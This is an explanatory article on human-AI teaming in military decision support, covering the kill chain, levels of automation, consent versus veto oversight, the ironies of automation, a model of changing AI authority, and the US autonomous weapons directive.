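# Human-AI teaming in military decision support: how it works, how autonomy is managed, and what the studies show

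## AI decision support in the military and the terms used to study it

In military decision support, human-AI teaming means that staff share work with software that gathers information, ranks options or proposes actions, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance and personnel as well as for choosing what to attack. By 2026 the systems had become an ordinary part of armed conflict, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), published on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They are used mostly in planning and targeting, before any weapon is fired, but they also help staff evaluate attacks afterwards.

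In a hypothetical example of how people and software divide the work, a drone films a road, and an AI program trained to recognise objects marks one vehicle as a rocket launcher. Other software combines the video with radio intercepts and satellite pictures, and ranks the vehicle fourth on a list of possible targets. An intelligence analyst watches the footage and confirms or rejects the label. A military lawyer advises on whether an attack would be lawful, and a commander then approves or refuses the strike.

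### From detection to strike assessment

Targeting means selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) makes it a function of command, with contributions from intelligence staff, operators, planners and lawyers. It distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets that staff know about early enough to include in a plan, from dynamic targeting, for those they learn about too late. The launcher on the road is a dynamic target because nobody had planned for it. Mobile targets can also be deliberate, since planners can schedule attacks on many of them.

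US joint doctrine, in *JP 3-60* (2018), breaks dynamic targeting into steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff. Soldiers often call the sequence the "kill chain".

To find the launcher, software scans more video than any team could watch. This was the first job of the US programme Project Maven. An analyst then decides whether the object the software marked really is a launcher. To fix its position, software compares data from several sensors, and a person checks that the feeds show the same vehicle. Software then tracks the vehicle and raises an alert when it stops. A person decides whether following this vehicle is a good use of the drone.

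Most of the judgement occurs in the "target" step. Software can rank the vehicle against others, propose a weapon and estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. Some countries already use computers to make that estimate, as the ICRC noted in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and commanders use it as one source among several when they judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The lawyer interprets the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when the military may use force. On the ICRC's reading of the law, software may inform the decision about whether an attack is lawful, but a person must make it.

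During the engagement, software can show which aircraft is close enough and carries a suitable weapon. The crew carries out the order and can report any changes. Afterwards, AI can compare images from before and after the strike, and people judge whether the attack achieved its purpose and whether to repeat it.

These six steps are part of a longer cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another. Blanchard and Bruun found reports of AI being used to draw up lists and execute missions, but thought its use in setting goals was still "more of an aspiration than an actuality".

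### How a ranked list shapes a decision

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the software by whether it produces descriptions, predictions or recommendations. Labelling a vehicle a "rocket launcher" is a description, forecasting where it will drive next is a prediction, and placing it on the target list with a suggested weapon is a recommendation. One system may produce all three. Older military software often did related work with fixed rules, for example computing an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gave the same answer to the same input. Programs that learn from data adapt better to new material, but their users often cannot follow how an input led to an output.

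A ranked list of possible targets can limit a commander's choices even though it doesn't require anyone to act. Suppose the software marks 300 vehicles in a day and the analysts have time to examine only the top 40. The ranking then determines which 260 go unexamined. A launcher ranked 41st would be missed, although nobody decided to exclude it, and analysts would waste time on a farm truck ranked fourth. The commander formally decides on every strike, but chooses only among the candidates that analysts have examined and passed on. Blanchard and Bruun make this point about target prioritisation, which influences what users see and focus on. This influence matters more because so much of the work happens early. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

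The ICRC warns that a single mistake can also compound across the whole process when one system's output is another's input. A person at the end of that process who approves based on the output alone has become a "rubber stamp". Nadibaidze and colleagues therefore use the word "support" with caution, because it assumes a benefit that still has to be demonstrated.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

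The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose targets and attack them without further input from its operator. The full definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons whose operators can override them but do not have to approve their attacks. Such a weapon does not have to contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

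An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farm truck for a launcher can fire at once, but the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if people act on it. They have a chance to catch the error first, and how often they do so is an empirical question. The law also treats the two differently. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only ranks vehicles appears to fall outside it.

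Whether a system counts as decision support or as a weapon depends partly on how a force configures it. In manual mode, the operator of the Patriot air defence system decides whether to engage, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the selected target on its own. The distinction can also depend on policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the defence company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to complete a mission under supervision, but that its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target.

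### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reserve "automation" for technology that performs a narrow, well-defined task as programmed. They reserve "autonomy" for technology that can make decisions independently of human control, adapt to situations its designers did not foresee and, to some extent, direct its own actions. They concede that the boundary is partly subjective, because all these machines run on algorithms.

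*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, by a committee of the US National Academies, defines autonomy differently, as a matter of degree that has more to do with independence than intelligence. Describing an agent's autonomy means specifying whom it is independent of and what it may do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, even if its program is simple, while a soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy. This usage suits decision support better because each task can have its own level of autonomy, based on how much of the task the machine may do without a person's action. Researchers have built numbered scales of these levels.

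Military writers more often describe the human role in terms of a loop. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) gives the usual meanings. A person in the loop must authorise the use of force. A person on the loop supervises a system that can find and fire on targets, and may have only a short time to stop it. With the person out of the loop (Bode writes "off the loop"), the system acts without human involvement or oversight. In system design, "in the loop" corresponds to a consent setting, where nothing happens until someone approves, and "on the loop" to a veto setting, where the machine's choice stands unless someone intervenes.

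These phrases mean little until someone specifies which decision they refer to. In the launcher example, the commander is in the loop for the strike, but nobody is in the loop for the ranking that left 260 vehicles unexamined. Bode objects that talk of the loop draws attention to the end of the process and away from earlier stages such as data preparation, and that a person placed at the end may have no real influence. Officials can also use the term loosely. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, 2026), a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its definitions include weapons that need no operator input after activation.

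### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can be a member of a team. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argued in 2021 that designers should stop thinking of AI systems as teammates. In his view, users who expect a teammate will be misled and then disappointed, and terms such as "supertool" make it clearer that the machine serves a person who stays in control.

The National Academies committee acknowledged that the AI systems of its day fell well short of good teammates, but it kept the term "team" because, in its view, a team is defined by interdependence. A soldier relies on a rifle and a map, but neither has a role to coordinate with the soldier's. A search dog does, and armed forces have long worked with animals without regarding them as people. The committee also thought the metaphor was useful to designers because it directs them to what good human teams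 do, such as backing each other up and adapting when demands change. Lyons and colleagues add a psychological reason. A pilot treats an autopilot as part of the controls but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted wingman, because the pilot would have to depend on a partner whose actions are not fully predictable.

Both sides agree that the person should be in charge, and the committee expressly denied that teammates must have equal authority. Their remaining disagreement is about whether people work better with a machine designed to offer information unprompted and explain what it will do next, or with one designed to be predictable and follow instructions. The term "human-AI team" can be used without settling this question, to mean people and an AI system that depend on each other's work and serve a shared goal. The analyst and the ranking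 software meet that description, regardless of what status the software is given.

### What studies measure

Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles and gets 85 right. Reliance is what the analyst does with those labels. An analyst who accepts all 100 relies on the software heavily, and wrongly in 15 cases. Another who accepts 85 may have rejected exactly the 15 errors, or may have rejected 15 correct labels and accepted every wrong one. The acceptance rate is 85% either way, so careful studies measure reliance separately for right and wrong outputs.

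Trust is an attitude. Lyons and colleagues use a standard definition, the willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but people's answers may not match their behaviour. An analyst who has ten seconds to review each vehicle may distrust the software but accept its labels anyway. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability in each situation.

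Automation bias is a failure of reliance in which a person follows the machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. An analyst shows automation bias by confirming the software's label of "launcher" when the video plainly shows a farm truck. If the video is too blurred to tell, confirming the label is only a mistake, because the analyst had no clear evidence to check. Researchers also count it as automation bias when someone overlooks a launcher in plain view because the software did not flag it.

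Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, the commander might know that the launcher has stopped beside a school, that a strike there would endanger children, and that lessons end in twenty minutes. Experimenters often test situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking questions. Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers commonly measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. A low score can also indicate a problem, because someone with too little to do may stop paying attention.

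Decision quality is often the hardest measure to establish. An experimenter who planted the launchers in the video knows the right answers, but a course of action (a proposed plan with forces, timing and routes) has no known right answer, so experts have to grade it. Even where the truth is known, a single accuracy figure can combine errors of different kinds, such as missing a launcher and killing a farmer. Measures of time also need care, because software may halve the minutes an analyst spends on each vehicle without shortening the time to a decision if every case then waits for the lawyer. The ICRC also warns that faster operations can raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

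### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a human-AI team performs well depends on what it is compared with. A team shows augmentation if the person does better with AI than without it, and synergy if the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose an analyst alone identifies 70 percent of vehicles correctly, the software alone 85 percent, and the analyst using the software 80 percent. This team shows augmentation but not synergy, because it does better than the analyst alone but worse than the software alone.

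The software mislabels about 15 of every 100 vehicles. If the analyst corrects 6 of those errors but overrules 11 correct labels, the pair labels 85 + 6 − 11 = 80 correctly, 5 fewer than the software alone. If the two make their mistakes independently, both are wrong on only 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5 percent of vehicles, so an analyst who always knew which label to trust would reach 95.5 percent. If the analyst instead also mislabels every vehicle the software mislabels, the pair can label at most 85 percent correctly, and synergy is impossible.

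Which comparison matters depends on the decision being made. Where law or policy requires a person to decide, the software cannot be used alone, and a commander can use augmentation to judge whether analysts should have it. Synergy shows whether the person adds accuracy. Even a person who adds none may be needed to judge lawfulness and to answer for the result, and a score for identifying vehicles does not measure either of those roles.

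### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study can settle how well human-AI teams work in war. Theories predict where a division of labour will fail, but not how often. Official rules record what people are supposed to do, and surveys record what officers say they would do. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of one setting, but usually with volunteers who have nothing at stake. Exercises involve real staffs under realistic pressure, but seldom include a comparison group that works without the AI. Wartime records describe actual use, but they are partial, often secret, and rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Field studies in hospitals and other civilian workplaces have real stakes and often a known right answer, but no enemy trying to deceive the machine. Systematic reviews, which find and select studies by rules set in advance, can reveal a pattern across many experiments,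 but combining studies cannot make up for the battlefield conditions they lacked.

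## Theories of how to divide decisions between people and machines

The oldest theory gives each job to whichever party does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what "men" did better and what machines did better. People were better at perceiving patterns of light or sound, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and reasoning deductively. Such a list goes out of date as machines improve. Project Maven, for example, gave software the job of picking a rocket launcher out of drone video, which requires perceiving a pattern of light, a task Fitts gave to people. International meetings have not produced an agreed replacement, as the engineer Thomas Sheridan notes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, perhaps because sensors and computers keep getting better.

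### Ten levels for a single decision

Fitts's list also leaves out arrangements in which a person and a machine share one decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, at a time when nobody could build a robot to do such work alone. They proposed a range of levels to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Most later writers use a condensed version of their table:

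| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to stop it, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
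| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Level 5 is the consent setting. Veto can mean level 6, where a person can stop the action beforehand, or level 7, where a person can only reverse it afterwards. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) uses "veto" for level 7 in a drone simulation, because participants could change a label that the software had already applied. The two levels are very different for weapons, because a strike, unlike a label on a map, cannot be reversed.

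The original table ran to three pages and had separate columns for what the person and the computer did. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". An attack on the launcher takes many such steps, and a single number for the whole system does not show how they differ.

### A separate level for each stage

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer sets a level of automation for each stage, then checks how that choice affects the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The designer also considers how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

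In the launcher example, the software scans all the drone video without anyone approving individual frames, so gathering runs at level 7 or higher. Analysis runs at two levels. An analyst confirms or rejects the label on each of the top 40 vehicles, which is level 5. The software in effect decides on the other 260, which is level 8 if analysts can scroll down to find them and level 9 if the display shows only vehicles above a cut-off. At the choosing stage, the software suggests a weapon and the commander decides, which is level 4. The crew then fires on the commander's order, which is close to level 1.

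On a single scale, the launcher system would probably rate 4 or 5, because a person approves every strike. Rating each stage separately is more informative, and it makes it easier to see a weakness in some common advice. Rebensky and colleagues repeat this advice, which is to automate information gathering and analysis heavily but keep automation low for choosing and acting when mistakes would be grave. The launcher system follows it exactly, but low automation at the choosing stage protects only against bad proposals and can't restore an option that an earlier stage removed.

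### The objection from interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that levels of autonomy are the wrong basis for designing a team. They thought the four stages highlighted differences between functions but ignored how people and machines depend on each other while performing them.

One of their complaints is that the levels are not really ordered from low to high. A party that fetches options may hold more power than the one that chooses among them, even though fetching looks like the lesser function. This can happen when the fetcher can also filter the options and the chooser has no other way to learn what they were. The case of the 260 vehicles is an example of this problem.

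Another complaint is that "autonomy" has two meanings, and one scale cannot measure both. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do the work without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. Software that could find, rank and choose targets without help, but did so only on request, would be fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed. How autonomous a machine is also depends on how broadly the task is defined. A car that can drive itself only on empty roads is fully autonomous at that task but only partly autonomous at driving in general.

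The scale also describes work as a sequence, although much of it happens at the same time. Johnson and colleagues noticed that in the original description of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", yet the table's list of human functions does not include stopping it. To use a veto, a person needs to watch the machine while it works, understand what it is about to do, and have a control that halts it, none of which the level number guarantees.

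The group's alternative is coactive design, which starts from what each party needs from the other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in a shared activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the activity cannot go ahead without them. For example, the crew cannot lawfully fire without the commander's order. Others are soft, meaning they improve the activity but are not required, such as a warning that the launcher has started to move or a message that the software is running behind.

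Meeting one need often creates another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to see obstacles then needs to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a force that uses software to search its video needs someone to check the software.

To apply the method, a designer lists what the person and the computer each do and what each needs from the other. For the approval step in the 2011 article, the person needs an action to approve, the reasoning behind it and the computer's confidence in it. The computer needs the approval and any constraints on how to act. The designer then builds the system so that each party can see the other's relevant state (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability) and influence the other's behaviour (directability).

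Two targeting systems can both be at level 5 of the scale and still differ greatly on this analysis. One shows the analyst only the word "launcher" and a button. The other also shows the video clip, a confidence score and the next most likely label, and lets the analyst record that farm trucks use this road so that later rankings take it into account. An analyst is much more likely to catch an error with the second system.

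The evidence that coactive design produces better teams is thin. The group used it in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries controlled simulated robots in three disaster-response tasks. The contest compared whole teams, so its results cannot separate the effect of the design method from the skill of the programmers. Coactive design also produces a long table of relationships, whereas the scale produces a number, which is easier to write into a specification or vary in an experiment.

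That convenience helps explain why the older approach survives. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) still lists "optimal function allocation" between people and AI as a key part of its military framework. Sheridan, however, argued in a journal debate covered in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of dividing functions may be unachievable, and that design will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

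### Why reliable machines leave people unprepared

Keeping a person in reserve assumes that the person will be ready when needed. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation undermines this readiness. The paper draws on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated what they could and left operators the rest, which was usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it failed.

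Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have lost them, and takeover usually demands more skill than average because something has gone wrong. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Operators need a current picture of the process as well. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up, but someone who must take over in seconds has no time to do this.

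Monitoring is no easier. Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over this task, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper problem arises if an organisation installed the computer because it decides better and faster than people. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because a person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

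These problems grow as the machine improves. Suppose the targeting software produces 100 labels an hour. If 8 of them are wrong, an analyst sees an error every seven and a half minutes on average and gets regular practice at spotting them. If only one label in a thousand is wrong, an error appears once every ten hours on average, and an analyst may go a whole shift without seeing one. If an enemy then finds a decoy that fools the software, it makes many errors in a short time, and the analysts have had little reason to doubt it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

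The argument is stronger for veto than for consent. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for their own work, and an analyst who must approve every label is at least looking at each one. But requiring an action does not guarantee attention. Plants made operators keep written logs to hold their attention, and Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An analyst can likewise click "approve" without thinking about the label.

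She suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator training in general strategies for unfamiliar faults, and machines that fail obviously. A targeting cell could have analysts search some raw video every day without the software, though this would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

### An illustrative comparison of consent and veto

The choice between consent and veto involves a similar tradeoff between time and errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 100 identifications an hour, of which 8 are wrong. Under consent, a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each one, or 50 minutes in all, and catches 60 percent of the errors. Under veto, the reviewer skims the list in 15 minutes (9 seconds an item) and catches 30 percent.

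| Identifications per hour | Setting | Review time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Veto | 15 minutes | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 100 | Consent | 50 minutes | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 300 | Veto | 45 minutes | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| 300 | Consent | 150 minutes | 14.4 | 9.6 |

At 100 identifications an hour, one reviewer can manage either setting, and consent leaves 2.4 fewer errors. At 300 an hour, consent takes 150 minutes of work for every hour of output, so it needs two and a half reviewers. A single reviewer would have 12 seconds for each item, less than the 30 seconds that consent requires.

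A reviewer who always spends 30 seconds on each item checks 120 items an hour and lets only about 4 errors through. But the queue grows by 180 items every hour, so many launchers will have driven away before anyone looks at them.

A reviewer who speeds up to 12 seconds per identification clears the queue, but the catch rate at that speed is unknown. If it drops to 30 percent, 16.8 errors remain, the same number as under veto, and the review takes 15 minutes longer. The setting still requires a person to approve every identification, so an auditor who checked only the setting would see no change.

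The reviewer could also mix the settings, giving 42 items the full 30 seconds and skimming the other 258, which just fits into the hour. If errors are spread evenly, this leaves 15.8 errors, barely better than veto alone. But if the software's confidence scores placed half of the 24 errors among those 42 items, 13.2 would remain. The improvement comes from knowing where errors are likely to be, and under coactive design, designers ensure that people and machines share this kind of information.

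### A cost rule for choosing the setting

The example leads to a simple rule. Let p be the share of identifications that are wrong, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Let t be the review time per item in minutes, w the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, and h the harm done by delay while an item waits. The expected cost of each item is then:

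p·(1 − d)·L + w·t + h

Subtracting the cost under one setting from the cost under the other shows that consent is cheaper when

p·Δd·L > w·Δt + Δh

where Δ means the value under consent minus the value under veto. The left side is the loss that the extra checking prevents, and the right side is what the checking costs in time and delay.

With the figures above, and ignoring delay, Δt is 0.35 minutes and Δd is 0.30. Consent is worthwhile if L is greater than 0.35 ÷ (0.08 × 0.30), or about 14.6 minutes of the reviewer's time. The same threshold follows from the table, where 35 extra minutes of review catch 2.4 extra errors. Killing a farmer is worse than losing 15 minutes of a reviewer's time, so consent is clearly worthwhile when a strike on a vehicle can wait. For a rocket already falling on a base, Δh can exceed all the other terms, because half a minute of delay may mean that the defence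 fires too late.

The rule depends on several inputs that can change. The hourly volume cancels out while the reviewer has time to spare, but once the hour is full, each minute spent on one item is taken from another, and w rises steeply. If the software improves until 1 percent of its identifications are wrong, the break-even loss rises from 14.6 minutes to about 117, which seems to favour veto. But if Bainbridge was right, d also falls as errors become rare, so measuring the catch rates once is not enough.

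For weapons, d under veto should count only the errors that someone catches before they cause harm. The formula also leaves out correct identifications that a reviewer wrongly rejects, and any law or order that requires a person to decide takes precedence over its result. Experiments are needed to measure how catch rates change with the setting.

### A formal model of changing authority

Since volume and uncertainty change from hour to hour, a designer may want the setting to change with them. Johnson and colleagues, who had worked on such systems for years, wrote in 2014 that the main difficulty was knowing what to adjust and when. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, turned the question into equations. They used system dynamics, a method that follows quantities over time by specifying how fast each one changes. Their central equation is:

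dU/dt = k1·T + k2·S − k3·σ

U is the AI's authority, meaning how much it may do without a person, and dU/dt is the rate at which that authority changes. T is the person's trust in the AI, and S is shared situation awareness, or how closely the person's and the AI's pictures of the mission agree. σ is uncertainty in the environment. The constants k1, k2 and k3 set how strongly T, S and σ count. Authority therefore grows with trust and shared awareness, and uncertainty slows that growth.

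Maathuis and Cools applied the model to an invented operation. A force plans to disable the air defence network of a coastal city for 60 minutes by a cyberattack, which might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. A planner and an AI have an hour to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The starting values are T = 0.40, S = 0.25 and σ = 0.35, with k1 = 0.45, k2 = 0.35 and k3 = 0.25. The first step is:

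dU/dt = 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18

Authority starts at 0.20, and one unit of model time at this rate would raise it to 0.38. The effects of shared awareness and uncertainty happen to cancel, so the whole increase comes from trust.

In the printed equation, uncertainty does little to limit the AI's authority. Even if uncertainty rose to 1, its term would be 0.25, less than the 0.2675 that trust and awareness contribute at the start, so uncertainty alone cannot lower authority from the starting position. Trust or shared awareness has to drop as well. This is consistent with Maathuis and Cools's simulation. For the first 30 minutes, expertise, trust and authority rose, and the score that balanced military advantage against civilian harm stayed slightly positive. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the AI's authority,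 and authority was abruptly withdrawn. The score was positive for only 44 percent of the hour, which Maathuis and Cools treated as a reason to delay, replan or abandon the attack.

Part of that result comes from the model's debatable assumption that military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority, and so falls when people take control back. But disabling an air defence network is worth the same to the attacker whoever approves the plan. Tying authority to trust is also risky. If T measures only how much the planner trusts the AI, a planner who trusts it too much will hand over more authority.

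The workload equation has a problem of its own. Maathuis and Cools print it as:

dC/dt = θ1·TR − θ2·(1 − U)

C is the person's mental workload, TR is the rate at which tasks arrive, and θ1 and θ2 are constants. The paper describes the last term as the relief that autonomy brings, and (1 − U) as the share of work that people still do by hand. The sign of the last term does not match this description. If authority rises from 0.20 to 0.80, the manual share falls from 0.80 to 0.20, so the equation subtracts less and workload grows faster by 0.6·θ2, although delegation should reduce it. Replacing the last term with −θ2·U, or changing its sign to plus, would fix this.

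This may be a printing error that is not in the simulation code. However, the printed sign is consistent with a feedback loop elsewhere in the paper, in which giving the AI more authority means the person has more supervising to do. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which this kind of burden outweighed the computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A usable model would need separate terms for the help and the burden, with the size of each measured.

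Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective because it reproduces what doctrine leads them to expect, including the withdrawal of autonomy under uncertainty. But they built that withdrawal into the equation by putting a minus sign in front of k3·σ. A simulation with chosen parameters can show whether a set of assumptions is consistent and what follows from it, but not how officers behave. To learn how they behave, researchers would have to record when real operators raise or lower a system's authority and estimate k1, k2 and k3 from those records.

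## How military rules and system settings fix the level of autonomy

Other people make most of the decisions about a machine's autonomy before an operator uses it. Officials choose which system to buy, engineers build certain modes into it, and commanders rule out some of those modes, leaving the operator to choose from the rest. Official documents record many of these decisions, so they are good evidence of what a government intends but not of how a busy crew behaves.

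### From the requirement to the switch

Consider an invented gun that defends a base by shooting down rockets and drones. At least eight decisions affect how freely it may fire.

| Point | Who decides | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The service that wants the gun | Whether it needs an automatic mode at all |
| Design | Engineers | Which modes exist, what the display shows, how to stop the gun |
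| Testing | Test officials | The conditions in which each mode works reliably |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether forces can use the gun lawfully, and with what restrictions |
| Senior approval | Top defence officials | Whether to develop and field an autonomous mode |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders | When and against whom the force may fire |
| Orders | The local commander | Which mode to use, where and for how long |
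| Switch | The operator | The mode at this moment, within those orders |

People lower in the table can usually narrow the gun's autonomy but not widen it. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, US regional commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. They need specific approval before using or modifying it in a way that calls for senior review.

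Omissions in design are hard to fix later. If the display does not warn operators that the gun is about to fire, an order to "supervise" it accomplishes little. Tests also cover only the conditions that testers tried, so a gun that passed its trials against rockets may still misidentify a medical helicopter. The directive therefore requires realistic trials against opponents who adapt, and monitoring after fielding for changes that call for new tests.

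### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

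The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself once someone activates it. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if its design lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, which is close to a veto setting.

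Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends heavily on what counts as a specific group of targets. Three rocket launchers parked beside one bridge are a specific group, so a missile that homes in on them after an operator has selected them is semi-autonomous. All launchers of a given model are a class, so a missile that searches a valley for any launcher of that model is autonomous, even if an officer chose the model, the valley and the time.

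The directive's central rule is that the design of every weapon it covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The glossary does not define "appropriate". A US government paper of August 2018 called it a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the phrase requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control or a human in the loop. The officer who sends the missile into the valley can therefore meet the standard without seeing the launcher it hits.

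Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defense (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the test plans. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The three officials then check that tests have shown that operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual displays and training, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous under these rules, so adding an autonomous mode can trigger a review even if nobody plans to use it often.

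Four kinds of weapon skip this review, though they still need testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against equipment.

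The base-defence gun is exempt from senior review as long as it fires at rockets and drones under supervision. It would lose the exemption if the base set it to fire automatically at people climbing the fence. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### Why decision support falls largely outside

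Software that only ranks vehicles appears to be exempt because it is not a weapon system, however much it influences the choice of target.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising selected ones, provided an operator still selects what to attack. If the ranking software counted as part of such a weapon, it would still not need senior review. But it would have to pass realistic tests against enemy countermeasures, and its users would need training and a display they could readily understand. Those requirements would matter to the analyst in the launcher example if an enemy started using decoys.

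*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for going further and treating a software-run kill chain as a weapon system itself. This approach takes into account the software's effect on who gets attacked, but it is hard to limit, since a weather forecast also affects which targets a force attacks.

For now, other rules cover decision support. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for what they do with AI. Targeting doctrine and rules of engagement govern the strike itself. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian tabloid's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a new version of US targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role. Because this account is second-hand, it is weak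 evidence of what the doctrine now requires of people.

### US policy in 2026

The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A Washington Examiner opinion article from the week of the deadline, *Trump’s AI mandate*, treated the update as still to come, and there was no clear public sign of a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force. The Pentagon could have changed it without a public announcement, because the law requires it only to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

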